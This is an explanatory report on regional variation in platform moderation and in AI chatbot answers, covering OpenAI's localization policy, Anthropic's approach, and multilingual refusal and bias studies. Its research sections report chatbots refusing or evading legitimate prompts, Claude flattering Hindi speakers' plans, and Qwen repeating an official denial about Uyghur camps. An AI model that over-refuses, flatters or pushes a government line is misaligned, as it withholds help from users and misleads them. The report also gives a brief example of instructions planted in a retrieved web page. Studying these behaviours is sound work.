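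The Board received 558,235 appeals in 2024 and issued 65 decisions. A third of the appeals came from the United States and Canada, where fewer than a tenth of Facebook's users live. Sub-Saharan Africa accounted for 3 percent, and the Middle East and North Africa for 6 percent. People can only appeal if they know the Board exists and have time to write to it, so its caseload is a poor guide to where Meta makes the most mistakes.

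The Oversight Board's wider influence comes from its policy recommendations, which Meta must respond to but doesn't have to follow. Some have changed local enforcement. For example, Meta audited its slur lists for 22 countries that held elections in 2024.

The Board says that Meta has implemented, is working on or already does 74 percent of what it has recommended. That figure includes 89 recommendations still in progress and 47 for which Meta published no proof. By August 2025, published information showed that Meta had fully implemented 60 of the 315 recommendations in the Board's table, or 19 percent. Meta prefers a figure of 80 percent, which counts recommendations it has agreed only to explore.

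### What European law can demand

The Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 37 requires each of them to pay for an independent audit every year and to give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises. If the auditor finds problems, the company has one month to explain how it will fix them or why it won't. It must also publish the audit, minus confidential details. Regulators can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover for breaking the law.

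The platform selects and pays its auditor, who may be tempted to go easy on it. BSR's review had the same weakness. But in this case the law requires the platform to give the auditor access and to undergo a new audit every year.

The law also requires companies to consider regional and linguistic factors when they assess the risks their services create. They must publish indicators of their automated tools' accuracy but, as with moderator numbers, only for official EU languages. The audits likewise cover only a company's duties concerning risks in the EU, so Meta could pass without anyone reading a post in Amharic.

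Even in the EU, outside reviewers can't always see the content they are asked to judge. The law lets users take disputes to certified outside bodies, whose decisions don't bind the platforms. Platforms must still engage in good faith, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026). Between April 2025 and March 2026, the center disagreed with platforms in 65 percent of cases about posts removed under their rules on restricted goods. Users probably bring their strongest complaints, so this is not an error rate for all removals. In most disputes about suspended accounts, the center never saw the content at issue because platforms were "unable or unwilling" to supply it.

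The threat of a fine seems to change a company's priorities. Meta avoided a fine in November 2026 by promising the EU simpler reporting. But a year earlier, when it risked only criticism, it dropped BSR's request for clearer explanations of strikes.

### Why companies resist

One of Meta's main objections to BSR's advice was the resources it would require. Meta said that recruiting and training people with the right language skills takes longer than an emergency allows, and that maintaining a classifier for a smaller language requires large amounts of text. Both points are true, but neither is a good reason to withhold the results of the accuracy checks that Meta says it already runs in every market.

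Concerns about safety and about users gaming the rules are stronger objections to some kinds of disclosure than to others. Publishing a blocklist would show people which spellings to avoid, and BSR excluded such "adversarial" material when it asked for the moderators' guidance. Publishing an error rate for Hebrew would reveal only that enforcement in that language was weak, which users often discover anyway, as Quechua speakers did.

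Meta also argued that sorting hate speech by target carried "profiling risks". That would be a serious concern if staff had to guess users' religion or ethnicity, but BSR had asked Meta to classify the group a post attacks, which a reviewer can usually tell from the post itself.

Meta's remaining worry is that people will misread the numbers. It refused to publish even the size of its list of dangerous organizations, saying that without context the figure would be "data without meaning". But a company can publish the context too, and outsiders will draw worse conclusions if they have no data.

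### The checks in 2026

Meta still publishes an annual human rights report, but it will issue no more updates on BSR's review. It now covers its unfinished count of government requests in its reports on the Oversight Board. Turner (2026) reports in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* that Meta now notifies nearly everyone whose content it restricts under local law.

The Oversight Board has 20 members and funding from Meta through 2027. In June 2026 it raised concerns about due process in Meta's account bans, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026). In October the Oversight Board (2026) criticized Meta for removing activists' accounts before the US midterms and for restricting the ad accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, during an election. After Brazil's 2022 presidential election, the Board had asked Meta to publish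 measures of how well its election work performed. Four years later, Meta still reported activity, such as the number of accounts removed, but published no measure of effectiveness.

The Board is also seeking a role beyond Meta. In July it warned that leading AI models might be restricting free expression (Bell, 2026), and in October it published an open letter to AI developers. According to Sina Finance (2026), the letter's main demand was for overseers who are independent of the companies they oversee.

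## How do AI developers decide what may vary by country?

On February 6, 2026, OpenAI published its policy on regional versions of ChatGPT. The same day, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that the company was working with G42 on a version for the government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). G42 is an AI conglomerate chaired by the UAE president's brother, who is also the country's national security adviser. One person who worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would take a political line consistent with the monarchy's.

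OpenAI's policy rules out localization that changes the substance or balance of facts, but only in products it offers directly to consumers. The Emirati version is for a government, so OpenAI could build what the UAE reportedly wants without breaking this rule.

### Seven places where a difference can enter

Regional differences can enter a model before anyone writes a rule about a country. An LLM is first trained on text, and the law and security site Lawfare points out that the choice of text can change the model's answers. If most of the Arabic training text about a war comes from state newspapers, the model may repeat their account in Arabic and give a different one in English.

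After that, people called raters compare pairs of answers, and further training pushes the model toward the answers they prefer. Raters in Texas and Jakarta might disagree about whether advice on drinking was too frank, so where the company recruits raters can affect how the model answers.

A developer can also fine-tune a finished model, training it a little more on selected examples, and offer the result in one country. According to Albergotti, OpenAI makes local versions this way because retraining a model from the start would cost too much. Fine-tuning can improve how well a model handles a dialect by making better use of samples from its original training, but it can also teach the model to follow a political line.

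The other differences arise once the product is running. The developer can attach instructions to every conversation from one country. The product can retrieve passages from local documents, such as a tax code or a school curriculum, for the model to use. Filters can block a drafted answer, and the developer can refuse to serve a country at all.

| Where the difference enters | What a user can notice | How the developer can undo it |
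|---|---|---|
| Training text | Almost nothing | Train again, or partly correct it with later training |
| Raters' preferences | Almost nothing | Collect new ratings and train further |
| Fine-tuned regional version | Little, unless the developer labels it | Withdraw the version; removing one trait is harder |
| Instructions at deployment | Nothing, unless the developer discloses them | Edit the text, within minutes |
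| Retrieved documents | The sources, if the product lists them | Change the sources |
| Output filter | A missing or interrupted answer, often without a reason | Adjust the filter or switch it off |
| Blocking by location | The service doesn't open | Lift the block, unless a government imposed it |

The earlier in an AI system's development a regional difference arises, the harder it generally is to see and undo. Users can notice a clumsy filter because their questions go unanswered, but they get no such sign when a fine-tuned model fluently repeats the official account of a protest.

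Retrieved documents can affect a model's answers even if the model ignores any instructions in them. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gave text from tools and quoted documents no authority to instruct the model. If a ministry's web page contained an order to praise the minister, the model should ignore it. But if the product searches only the ministry's website, the model will still get its facts from the ministry.

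None of these methods is as reliable as geoblocking a post. Albergotti notes that models are somewhat unpredictable and that users can "jailbreak" them, or trick them into ignoring restrictions. If a government orders that a chatbot avoid a subject, the chatbot may still discuss it when someone phrases the question differently.

### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI's February policy is short and relies heavily on the Model Spec. The October 2025 Spec has five levels of authority: root, system, developer, user and guideline. In consumer products, localization may override only the lowest level, guideline. The Spec's section on taking an objective point of view is at the user level, so localization may not override it.

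Another section, "No topic is off limits", is only a guideline. It uses the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre as an example. A model breaks the guideline if it declines to discuss the massacre or avoids the question by describing the square's cultural significance. OpenAI's sample answer describes both the massacre and China's censorship of the subject.

Read literally, the promise would let a regional version override that guideline. The regional version probably still couldn't stay silent about Tiananmen, because a user-level rule on honesty also forbids deliberately withholding information that would materially change someone's understanding. But the section that most directly addresses censorship has the weakest protection. OpenAI could fix this by moving that section up one level.

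The exception for local law is much larger. In the October 2025 text, the limit on localization applies "except as it relates to legal compliance", so a law can override even objectivity. In February 2026 OpenAI added the condition that when ChatGPT omits something for legal reasons, it must tell the user in each response what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information.

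ChatGPT must also identify anything it adds. For example, if a country required every mention of a disputed border to include the government's claim, the user would see the claim and know why it was there.

On paper, this is better than what Meta offers in India, where notices on restricted posts don't name the authority behind the request. But Meta has published the questions it asks before it complies with a government request. OpenAI doesn't explain in its policy how it decides that a demand is a legal requirement, or whether it would challenge one in court. The policy also doesn't cover government pressure without a law behind it, such as Vietnam's demand that Threads show people less discussion of a traffic incident.

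The notices will be easiest to provide where a filter removes the text, because the same software can add the explanation. A fine-tuned model has to be trained to flag its own omissions, and it may still fail to. If the missing fact was never in its training text, the model has no omission to flag.

In March 2026 OpenAI added that it would never use system messages, its own instructions to the model, to intentionally compromise objectivity in products such as ChatGPT. It also wrote that the model's factual stance shouldn't drift because of hints in a conversation, and that users who want a different stance should have to ask for it. A user who mentions living in Dubai should therefore get the same account of a war as a user who mentions living in Dublin.

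According to Mowshowitz, the October 2026 revision of the Spec left the "red-line principles" unchanged. These include the limit on localization, so the promise and its legal exception appear to stand. But he found that OpenAI now puts more emphasis on preventing violations of "applicable laws" as a purpose of root-level rules, which nobody can override. He disliked the change. It also makes these rules depend partly on location, because applicable laws differ by country.

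In one of OpenAI's published examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should write it without a lecture on ethics. A khat farmer in Kenya, where the crop is legal, should get the same treatment. In Tanzania, the same plan would help someone commit a serious crime, so the model would presumably refuse. Both users could still get identical facts about the plant. The promise about "substance" covers only those facts, not which tasks the model will perform in each country.

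### Which versions the promises cover

OpenAI applies some limits to every deployment, including government deployments, and makes other promises only to users of its consumer products. It encourages, but doesn't require, developers and the administrators of organizations' ChatGPT subscriptions to follow the consumer promises too.

| OpenAI's commitment | Consumer ChatGPT | Organizations' versions and outside apps |
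|---|---|---|
| No use for severe harms such as terrorism, persecution or mass surveillance | Binding | Binding |
| No use for manipulation, large-scale exclusion or eroding civic participation | Binding | Binding |
| Safeguards for users' privacy | Binding | Binding |
| Easy access to safety-critical information | Binding | Encouraged |
| Openness about important rules, including legal omissions | Binding | Encouraged |
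| Localization leaves the substance and balance of facts alone | Binding, except where law requires otherwise | Encouraged |

There are sensible reasons for the gap. A debating app may need a model that argues for one side, and OpenAI lets developers instruct a model to, for example, oppose affirmative action. OpenAI acknowledges that the app's users may not know about the instruction, but says anyone can use consumer ChatGPT for a transparent experience.

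OpenAI's answer works for people who can choose which version they use. Albergotti reports that the global ChatGPT will remain available in the UAE, but that it will change where Emirati law prohibits content and will notify users when that happens. But a civil servant might be allowed to use only the government's version at work. If a government blocked consumer ChatGPT and kept its own version, OpenAI's answer would no longer help anyone there.

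The limits that apply everywhere might still restrict the Emirati version. OpenAI bans using its models to manipulate people or undermine their autonomy, and a chatbot that quietly promotes a ruling family's politics could fall under that ban. The policy doesn't define manipulation, though, and OpenAI has financial reasons to read the word narrowly. MGX, an investment company that G42 backs, bought OpenAI shares in October 2025, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was seeking another $50 billion when the story appeared.

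### Estonia and Chile

OpenAI chose a much less contentious example for its February policy. The company was piloting a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that incorporated local curricula and teaching methods. In its original announcement, OpenAI offered the Estonian government both ChatGPT Edu (its product for education systems) and access to its models for building other tools.

Shah (2026) reports in *Estonia gives high school students free ChatGPT access in pilot program* that the pilot covers nearly 20,000 10th and 11th grade students. Google is also taking part. Officials considered a ban on chatbots impractical and redesigned teaching methods instead. Estonian scientists helped develop the OpenAI product, according to The Innovator, and the program is meant to help students direct their own learning rather than just have a machine do their homework.

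Most of this changes how the model teaches. A student in Tallinn who asks for the answer to an equation may get a question back, but the correct answer is the same as anywhere else. OpenAI is working with the University of Tartu and Stanford to measure how AI affects learning among 20,000 students over time.

But a curriculum also covers history. Estonian schools teach that the Soviet Union occupied the country in 1940, while Russia's government maintains that Estonia joined legally. A version that follows the curriculum would describe an occupation, as most Western governments do. A study of learning outcomes wouldn't necessarily show whether it should also present the Russian position to a student who asks in Russian, or at what length.

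ChatGPT Edu also seems to be one of the organizational products for which OpenAI encourages but doesn't require keeping the promises it makes for consumer products. If so, OpenAI illustrated its localization policy with a product that isn't bound by most of the policy's promises about facts and disclosure.

Both projects relate to OpenAI for Countries, the company's program of partnerships with governments. OpenAI set a goal of ten projects for the program's first phase. It says many governments want AI they can build with OpenAI and adapt to their own context, not just a translation.

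The program also covers work that has little to do with how a chatbot answers in different regions. On November 17, 2026, OpenAI announced a partnership with Chile to support AI in public administration, train civil servants and help startups. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups* that the agreement is non-binding, includes no set investment and leaves the details for later. A deal with a country therefore doesn't prove that its citizens will get a different chatbot.

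### Anthropic relies more on judgment

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, puts more weight on a model's character than OpenAI does. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, the company says it wants Claude to have the values, knowledge and wisdom to act well in all circumstances. Mowshowitz thinks the October revision of OpenAI's Spec widened this difference by focusing on rules of action.

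Amanda Askell of Anthropic defended the idea of a common character in Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026). She accepted that people disagree about ethics but saw "a kind of shared ethics across people and cultures". She argued that people everywhere dislike manipulation and want others to respect them and look out for them without being paternalistic.

She is probably right about those preferences, but they don't settle many regional disputes. A Tanzanian official and a Kenyan farmer can both value respect and still disagree about whether a chatbot should help sell khat. A parent may think it disrespectful for a chatbot to answer a teenager's question about sex frankly, while the teenager may feel disrespected by an evasive answer.

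Anthropic says in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) that Claude should give opposing political views equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. The company developed an automated test for this and tried it on six models. Applying the standard in many countries requires someone to decide which views count as opposing, and a list made for American politics would be of little use in Lebanon.

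Relying on judgment makes it harder to tell intended variation from unintended variation. Suppose Claude answers a question about arranged marriage more cautiously in one language than in another. Perhaps nobody at Anthropic chose that difference, but the company wanted the model to take context into account. An outsider can't call it a violation as easily as they could if ChatGPT broke a written rule on the balance of facts. Anthropic looks for such patterns itself. Its *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) used 300,000 real conversations to compare the values Claude expressed.

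Like OpenAI's promises, Anthropic's constitution doesn't cover every model the company makes. Anthropic wrote it for its mainline, general-access models and says that some models for specialized uses don't fully fit it. A ministry that buys a specialized model can't assume that the constitution describes how that model behaves.

### When governments act on a chatbot's answers

China has made the most extensive legal demands. Its 2023 interim measures on generative AI required companies serving the public in mainland China to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibited, among other things, content that incites subversion of state power or undermines national unity. A provider that discovered unlawful content had to stop generating it, correct the problem through steps such as further training, and report it to the authorities. Services capable of influencing public opinion also needed a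 security assessment.

Because the Chinese measures refer to training, they have consequences outside China. A filter on a Chinese app affects only its users. But if a developer trains a model to avoid a subject and then publishes it for anyone to download, the model also avoids that subject for people in Brazil or Kenya, although the measures didn't require this for them. If they notice the avoidance, they can try to train it out.

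Turkey used an older method, the court order. In July 2025 a court in Ankara blocked some content from Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, after authorities said its answers insulted President Erdoğan and others. Grok replies to users publicly on X, so Turkey could treat its answers like anyone else's posts. But blocking an old answer doesn't stop the model from writing a similar one.

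That same week, xAI responded to Grok's praise of Hitler by removing an instruction that told the model not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. The change took one edit and applied to users everywhere. A developer can reverse an instruction like this more easily than something a model learned in training.

In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok because people were using it to make sexualized images of real people without their consent. X responded by stopping all users from using Grok on X to edit photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing. It also said it would block the generation of such images in countries where they were illegal, so people had more protection in some countries than in others.

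### A question about homosexuality

OpenAI's line between tone and substance is easiest to test on a subject where laws and opinions differ sharply. Suppose a man in a country that punishes sex between men asks ChatGPT, in Arabic, whether homosexuality is an illness.

Even word choice can go beyond acceptable regional variation. Arabic has a fairly neutral word for a gay man, *mithli*, and another common one, *shadh*, which means "deviant". A model that learned mostly from hostile newspapers might use the second and insult the user. The World Health Organization removed homosexuality from its list of diseases in 1990. An answer that omits this, or treats whether homosexuality is a disease as an open medical debate, differs in substance, however polite the wording.

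Next he asks what could happen to him if the police found out. A good answer depends on the country's law and how the police enforce it. Giving him those facts doesn't break OpenAI's promise, since a user in Norway who asked about the same country should get the same facts. Leaving out the penalty to avoid a sensitive subject could put him in danger.

Then he asks whether homosexuality should be legal. Under the October 2025 Spec, a model should answer most moral questions by presenting laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a side. But it should plainly say that fundamental human rights violations, such as slavery and genocide, are wrong. Human rights bodies have condemned laws that imprison people for being gay, while many governments defend them. Whichever way OpenAI classifies these laws, its policy requires the model to take the same position in Oslo and Abu Dhabi.

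The Spec's instructions on balance are harder to apply. A model should give each view attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". But acceptance of homosexuality varies enormously between countries. If OpenAI measures it separately in each one, the balance of the answer will vary by country, which the localization policy forbids. The two rules are consistent only if "acceptance" means worldwide acceptance, which someone would then have to estimate.

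Finally, suppose the country also bans "promoting" homosexuality. Albergotti imagines a user who asks about gay rights and gets a message that the *request* violates the law. Under OpenAI's policy, ChatGPT should instead state what type of information it has left out and why. The first message might make a frightened user think he has committed a crime by asking, while he would learn from the second that there is more information elsewhere.

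Someone also has to decide what "promotion" includes. A developer may remove the medical facts along with the arguments for legal reform if, like Meta in India, it risks more by allowing too much than by allowing too little.

### Should answers vary at all?

The best argument for accepting legal limits is that a government may otherwise block the service entirely. If it blocks ChatGPT, the man in the example also loses its help with a job application, a sick child or a foreign visa. Losing the chatbot would hurt him more than being told honestly that one subject is unavailable. A single worldwide standard would also be largely American, as the platforms' global rulebooks are.

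A developer can meet much of the demand for local relevance with a single policy. OpenAI's Model Spec includes a question about the jirga, a traditional council of elders in Afghanistan and Pakistan. The recommended answer explains why people value jirgas and mentions criticism that some rulings conflict with national law or human rights standards. The Spec rejects an answer that calls for modern courts to replace jirgas. An Afghan elder and a Swedish student could both read the recommended answer without feeling insulted or misled.

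Such a policy can mostly accommodate local languages, local laws and school curricula. The remaining demands are to omit facts or favor a government's opinions, and these usually serve officials more than users. A company that agrees to one such demand will find it harder to refuse the next. India's automated blocking shows how far a system for handling individual orders can grow.

It therefore seems reasonable to let the model's language, examples and legal information vary freely, but to omit facts only when a specific law requires it, and with a notice in the answer. This is close to OpenAI's policy for consumers. The weakness is that OpenAI doesn't require the same of versions for governments, where the pressure to adopt an official line is likely to be strongest.

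Albergotti expects governments to find AI harder to control than social media, partly because people can run small open models on their own phones. That would help a dissident with some technical skill more than an office worker in Abu Dhabi who asks the ministry's chatbot about a new law and has no reason to doubt the answer.

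## How much do model answers already vary by place and language?

A chatbot user sees only one answer and can't tell whether someone in another country or using another language would get a different one. Researchers can find out by sending a model the same prompts in many languages and from many countries. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues did this on an unusually large scale in *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, a paper for the NDSS security conference in February 2026. They sent 15 models sensitive prompts in 13 languages, through connections in 12 countries, and collected more than 700,000 replies.

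The researchers looked for hard refusals, in which a model declines outright, and soft refusals, in which it answers evasively, answers only in part or changes the subject. Soft refusals made up 14.3 percent of the replies to German prompts and 24.9 percent of the replies to Zulu ones. How bad this gap is for Zulu speakers depends on how the researchers chose the prompts and labeled the replies.

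### From 1,118 prompts to 700,000 replies

Freedom House, a US group that rates internet freedom, considers nine of the 12 countries not free or only partly free. The researchers added Germany, South Africa and the United States for comparison. For each country, they used news reports and conversations with people from there to collect statements and questions likely to make a model hold back. One prompt complained that China had deteriorated since Liu He became vice premier. Another claimed there was no real religious freedom in America. Of the 1,118 prompts, 550 concerned politics, 228 religion and 120 sexuality, while 114 were hate speech and 106 were other unsafe statements or requests. Ordinary users presumably get far fewer refusals than these prompts produced.

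The team wrote the prompts in English and translated them by machine, mostly with DeepL. They used Google Translate for Zulu and four other languages that DeepL did not cover. Twelve native speakers from the researchers' own group then checked the translations and made only minor edits.

The researchers picked ten prompts for each combination of country and subject and sent those to every model from every location, because sending every prompt that way would have cost about ten times as much. They also drew up to ten more at random from the rest. They sent each chosen prompt once in every language.

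Eight of the models ran on their developers' servers. The researchers reached them through a virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through a server in another country so that it appears to come from there. They confirmed each server's location with a separate database, because VPN companies sometimes misstate it. The other models ran on the researchers' own machines, where location can't affect the answers unless someone mentions it. The researchers tested one model, DeepSeek V3, both ways.

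### What counted as a soft refusal

Hard refusals are easy to spot, so the researchers had three LLMs label each reply and took a majority vote. For soft refusals, they used two LLMs and a classifier they had trained. The classifier flagged 54 percent of all replies, while the two LLMs flagged about 16 and 17 percent. Two people reviewed more than 12,000 labels and judged the classifier correct 91 percent of the time.

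In one example, a prompt called gay people a burden on society, and Gemini 2.0 Flash replied that it strongly disagreed and explained why. Both LLMs labeled this a normal answer, while the classifier labeled it a soft refusal. The researchers judged the classifier correct because the model had declined to go along with the user's view. Their definition therefore counts open disagreement with a bigoted claim as evasion. Ethical objections of this kind were the most common type of soft refusal, so the 24.9 percent for Zulu does not measure how often models withheld information.

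The classifier could also have partly learned to recognize touchy subjects instead of evasive answers. The researchers wrote 102 provocative prompts and 102 harmless ones, such as a remark about sunny weather, and had an older ChatGPT model answer each a hundred times. They appear to have used the answers to provocative prompts as examples of soft refusals, along with examples from two public datasets. The classifier scored 98.7 percent on test examples, but many of those were probably answers to the same prompts as the training examples. The researchers also don't report its accuracy for each language, so labeling errors could explain some of the gap between German and Zulu.

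### Differences between languages and between models

The gap between German and Zulu shrinks when hard refusals count too.

| Language of the prompt | Hard refusals | Soft refusals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | about 8.9% | 24.9% | 33.8% |
| German | 13.3% | 14.3% | 27.6% |
| Portuguese | about 6.6% | about 15.8% | 22.4% |

German had the highest rate of hard refusals of any language. (An appendix to the paper calls it the lowest, but the totals fit only the main text.) So a German speaker was more likely than a Zulu speaker to be refused outright, and less likely to get a vague or disapproving answer. Overall, the two languages were about 6 points apart. The widest gap in the table is between Zulu and Portuguese.

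The subject of a prompt affected refusals more than its language did. Models refused, in one way or the other, about 70 percent of the generally unsafe prompts, 53 percent of the hate speech and 42 percent of the prompts on sexuality, but only 17 percent of those on politics and 13 percent of those on religion.

Some of the largest gaps were between models given the same kinds of prompts. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 54.4 percent of prompts about sexuality in Germany, while GPT-4.1 refused 6.9 percent. DeepSeek's online service refused 41.4 percent of prompts about religion in China, while GPT-4o-mini refused 1.7 percent. When the researchers ran DeepSeek on their own machines, it refused about 24 percent of the same set, so the company's service probably added restrictions. Across all subjects, the online version gave soft refusals 26.8 percent of the time and the local version 23.2 percent,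 although the paper's abstract reverses these figures.

A reader can easily miss a soft refusal. When the researchers asked Qwen 3, a Chinese model, about the persecution of Uyghur Muslims, it replied that China's government had always respected ethnic minorities, and repeated the official denial that "re-education camps" existed. Length can be a clue, since the median refusal had 398 characters and the median full answer 906, but users who see only one reply have nothing to compare it with.

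### Did the user's location matter?

Lipphardt and colleagues sent prompts in every language from every location, so they could compare locations with the same mix of languages. Models refused most often through the Russian connection, at 33.0 percent, compared with an average of 29.8 percent. They suggest that regulation, culture or infrastructure might explain this. A simpler explanation is that several companies don't serve Russia, so the Russian average covers a different set of models.

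| Connection from | Online models that answered |
|---|---|
| Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey, United States | All eight |
| Russia | DeepSeek V3, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Grok 2 |
| China | DeepSeek V3 and two Gemini models |
| Cuba, Iran | DeepSeek V3 |

The three models that answered in Russia included Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had the highest refusal rate of all 15 models, but GPT-4.1, which had the lowest, was not available there. The average refusal rate in Russia could therefore be high even if each model refused Russians no more often than it refused everyone else.

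Comparisons are fairer among the eight countries with a full set of models, or within a single model. Refusal rates varied most by location for political prompts. Models refused these over a third more often than average when the connection came from Germany or Brazil. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused more than 50 percent of the prompts about German politics when the connection came from India, about 35 percent from Germany and about 29 percent from Brazil.

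That striking result rests on few prompts. The researchers used at most 20 about German politics for each location and chose up to half of those at random, apparently with a new draw each time, so the prompts sent through Indian and Brazilian connections may have partly differed. They also sent each prompt only once in each language, so they can't separate the effect of location from the ordinary variation in a model's answers to the same prompt. When they ran Qwen 2.5 on their own machines and told it where the user was, its refusal rate did not change significantly.

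*Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) compared refusals of political content from several countries and found that each model refused at similar rates across countries. Llama 8B refused often for every country, and Mixtral 8x7B rarely refused for any. These are older, smaller models, and the comparison didn't vary the user's location.

Chen and Koudas (2026) ran a better-controlled test of location in *Location, Location, Generation*. In October 2026 they asked ChatGPT and Gemini 300 English questions, such as where to find a plumber or which robot vacuum is best, and recorded the websites each answer cited. They sent every question twice under identical conditions to measure how much the sources change by chance, and counted only larger differences as effects of location.

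An app can tell a model where its user is, and the network connection can also suggest a location. Chen and Koudas varied the two separately. ChatGPT's answers changed with the city the app declared, but not with the network connection. Gemini's answers depended on the country of the connection rather than the declared location, even for questions that had nothing to do with place. They did not differ between New York and Los Angeles.

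An auditor who reaches ChatGPT through a VPN in Nairobi might therefore find no difference, even if ChatGPT treats users differently when an app sets their location to Kenya. This also makes a real location effect more plausible for Gemini than for OpenAI's models in the NDSS results. But Chen and Koudas measured sources in answers backed by web search, and location may affect refusals differently. They also used the companies' developer interfaces, not the consumer apps.

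*Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested five models with an instruction that gave only the user's location. The models sometimes brought the location into answers to unrelated requests.

### What newer models do

Lipphardt and colleagues tested models from early 2025 or before, and developers have since replaced most of them. Newer models very rarely refuse harmless requests, at least in the languages their developers test. Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 on requests that touched on sensitive subjects but deserved an answer. According to the model's September 2026 system card, a report on its safety testing, the refusal rate was zero through the developer interface and 0.34 percent on claude.ai, the consumer service.

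That average covers Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian, but not German or Zulu. If each language had the same number of prompts, the rate in one of them could be as high as 2.4 percent with the same average. The figures can't be compared directly with the NDSS figures, because many of the NDSS prompts were hateful or dangerous, and a good model should refuse some of those.

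Outright refusals are now a small part of the variation between languages. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) studied what 11 models from early 2026 wrote when they did answer, including GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. It covered 16 languages, including Swahili. On each of 14 topics, such as immigration and healthcare, each model wrote ten passages in favor of something, ten against it and ten that were supposed to be neutral. The models refused only about 1 percent of all requests.

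The researchers then used software to turn each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and to find the line along which a model's own arguments for and against were best separated. The neutral passages fall somewhere along that line. If a model's neutral passages on immigration are closer to its case in favor when it writes in Thai than when it writes in English, Thai and English readers are getting different versions of neutral. This method doesn't require anyone to decide which position is truly neutral.

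The language of the prompt explained about five times as much of the systematic variation as the choice of model did. A language that pushed models one way on democracy could push them the other way on another topic. The 11 models also shifted in similar ways, so a Thai speaker who switched to another company's chatbot would probably get much the same slant.

The NDSS study found that models differed enormously, but it measured what they refuse rather than how they describe a subject. Developers decide separately what their models should refuse, but they probably train them on much of the same text in each language. That would explain why models differ in what they refuse but describe subjects similarly, though neither study tested this explanation.

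Amayuelas and colleagues also found that all systematic differences together made up only 12 percent of the total variation. The other 88 percent came from differences among the ten neutral passages that a model wrote on one topic in one language, each from a differently worded prompt. The split was the same when the researchers turned off the randomness in the models' writing, so the differences among passages came from the wording of the prompts rather than chance. A journalist who asks a chatbot a question once in Thai and once in English and publishes the difference has mostly measured the effect of phrasing.

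Because wording matters so much, what looks like an effect of language could come from translation. To estimate this risk, Amayuelas and colleagues swapped near-synonyms, such as "about" and "regarding", within one language. The swap moved the neutral point by 0.163 on their scale, compared with 0.284 for a change of language and 0.085 for a change of model. The language effect is larger than the effect of a typical change of wording, but not by much. The researchers used only one translation of each phrase, and they say a second, independent one would be needed to settle whether translation explains the effect.

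The language of a prompt can also change which country's rules a model assumes. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) gave seven models 60 short prompts in both English and Chinese about taxes, labor rights and public services, without naming a country. When the models were told to give a single answer, 74.5 percent of the English replies assumed US rules and 53.3 percent of the Chinese replies assumed China's. All seven models showed the same tendency, including the three from Chinese developers.

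A Chinese student in Berlin who asks about unemployment insurance in Chinese could get a fluent explanation of the wrong country's system. When models were not told to give one answer, they more often compared several countries or answered in general terms. Swahili would be a harder test because a model that infers the country from the language would still have to choose between Kenya and Tanzania.

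### Whether anyone intended the differences

None of these tests can show whether a developer intended a difference. Lipphardt and colleagues offer only guesses about why models are more cautious in Zulu. The cause may be limited training data in Zulu or, "more concerningly", intentional bias. Software might also split harmless Zulu words into pieces that resemble forbidden ones.

A developer can sometimes measure how much its own models' answers vary. In its study of Claude's values, Anthropic had software label conversations drawn equally from 20 languages and three models. After adjusting for what people asked about and the values they expressed, it found that Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic, where it praised people's ideas more and joked more. In English and Russian, Claude was more likely to challenge assumptions and ask for evidence. Anthropic gives the example of two people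 who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and get different impressions of how good it is.

Anthropic writes that these values vary "in ways we didn't deliberately choose". It doesn't yet know what causes the differences or how many of them users would want. Some extra politeness in Hindi may suit Hindi speakers, but they could lose money if Claude is also less likely to mention a serious flaw in a plan.

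### Safety tests by governments and native speakers

Governments have also begun testing models across languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise in which AI safety institutes and other public bodies from Singapore, Japan, Kenya, the United Kingdom and several other places tested two models in ten languages. The prompts covered subjects including crime, privacy and intellectual property, and people who knew each language judged whether the replies were acceptable.

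In tests of Mistral Large and Gemma 2, on average 85.1 percent of one model's replies and 73.7 percent of the other's were acceptable. Both models were generally a little less safe outside English, but stayed within about 10 to 15 percent of their English results. However, both handled privacy worse in English than in some other languages. The models are old by now, and most of the results come from a single run.

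The exercise was mainly meant to improve testing methods, and its findings about those methods are less dated. An AI judge also labeled the replies, and its labels differed from the human reviewers' on 18.9 percent of the Japanese replies and 15 percent of the Telugu ones. In the most common kind of disagreement, a reply began with a warning but then gave harmful information, and the AI judge accepted it because of the warning. An auditor who relied only on such a judge could mistake a difference in the judge's accuracy between two languages for a difference in the model's behavior.

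Reviewers also noticed that models tended to avoid direct rejections in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, where a blunt no would be impolite. This makes hard and soft refusals more difficult to tell apart. Software trained on English could classify a polite Japanese refusal as evasive, even if a Japanese reader would clearly understand it as a no.

Translated prompts can also stop testing what they were written to test. One prompt in the exercise was about misusing T.S. Eliot's work. The reviewers of the Cantonese replies had in mind Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where Eliot's copyright expired in 2016, so the request was legal. A model that refused it would have scored well for safety despite turning down a legitimate user.

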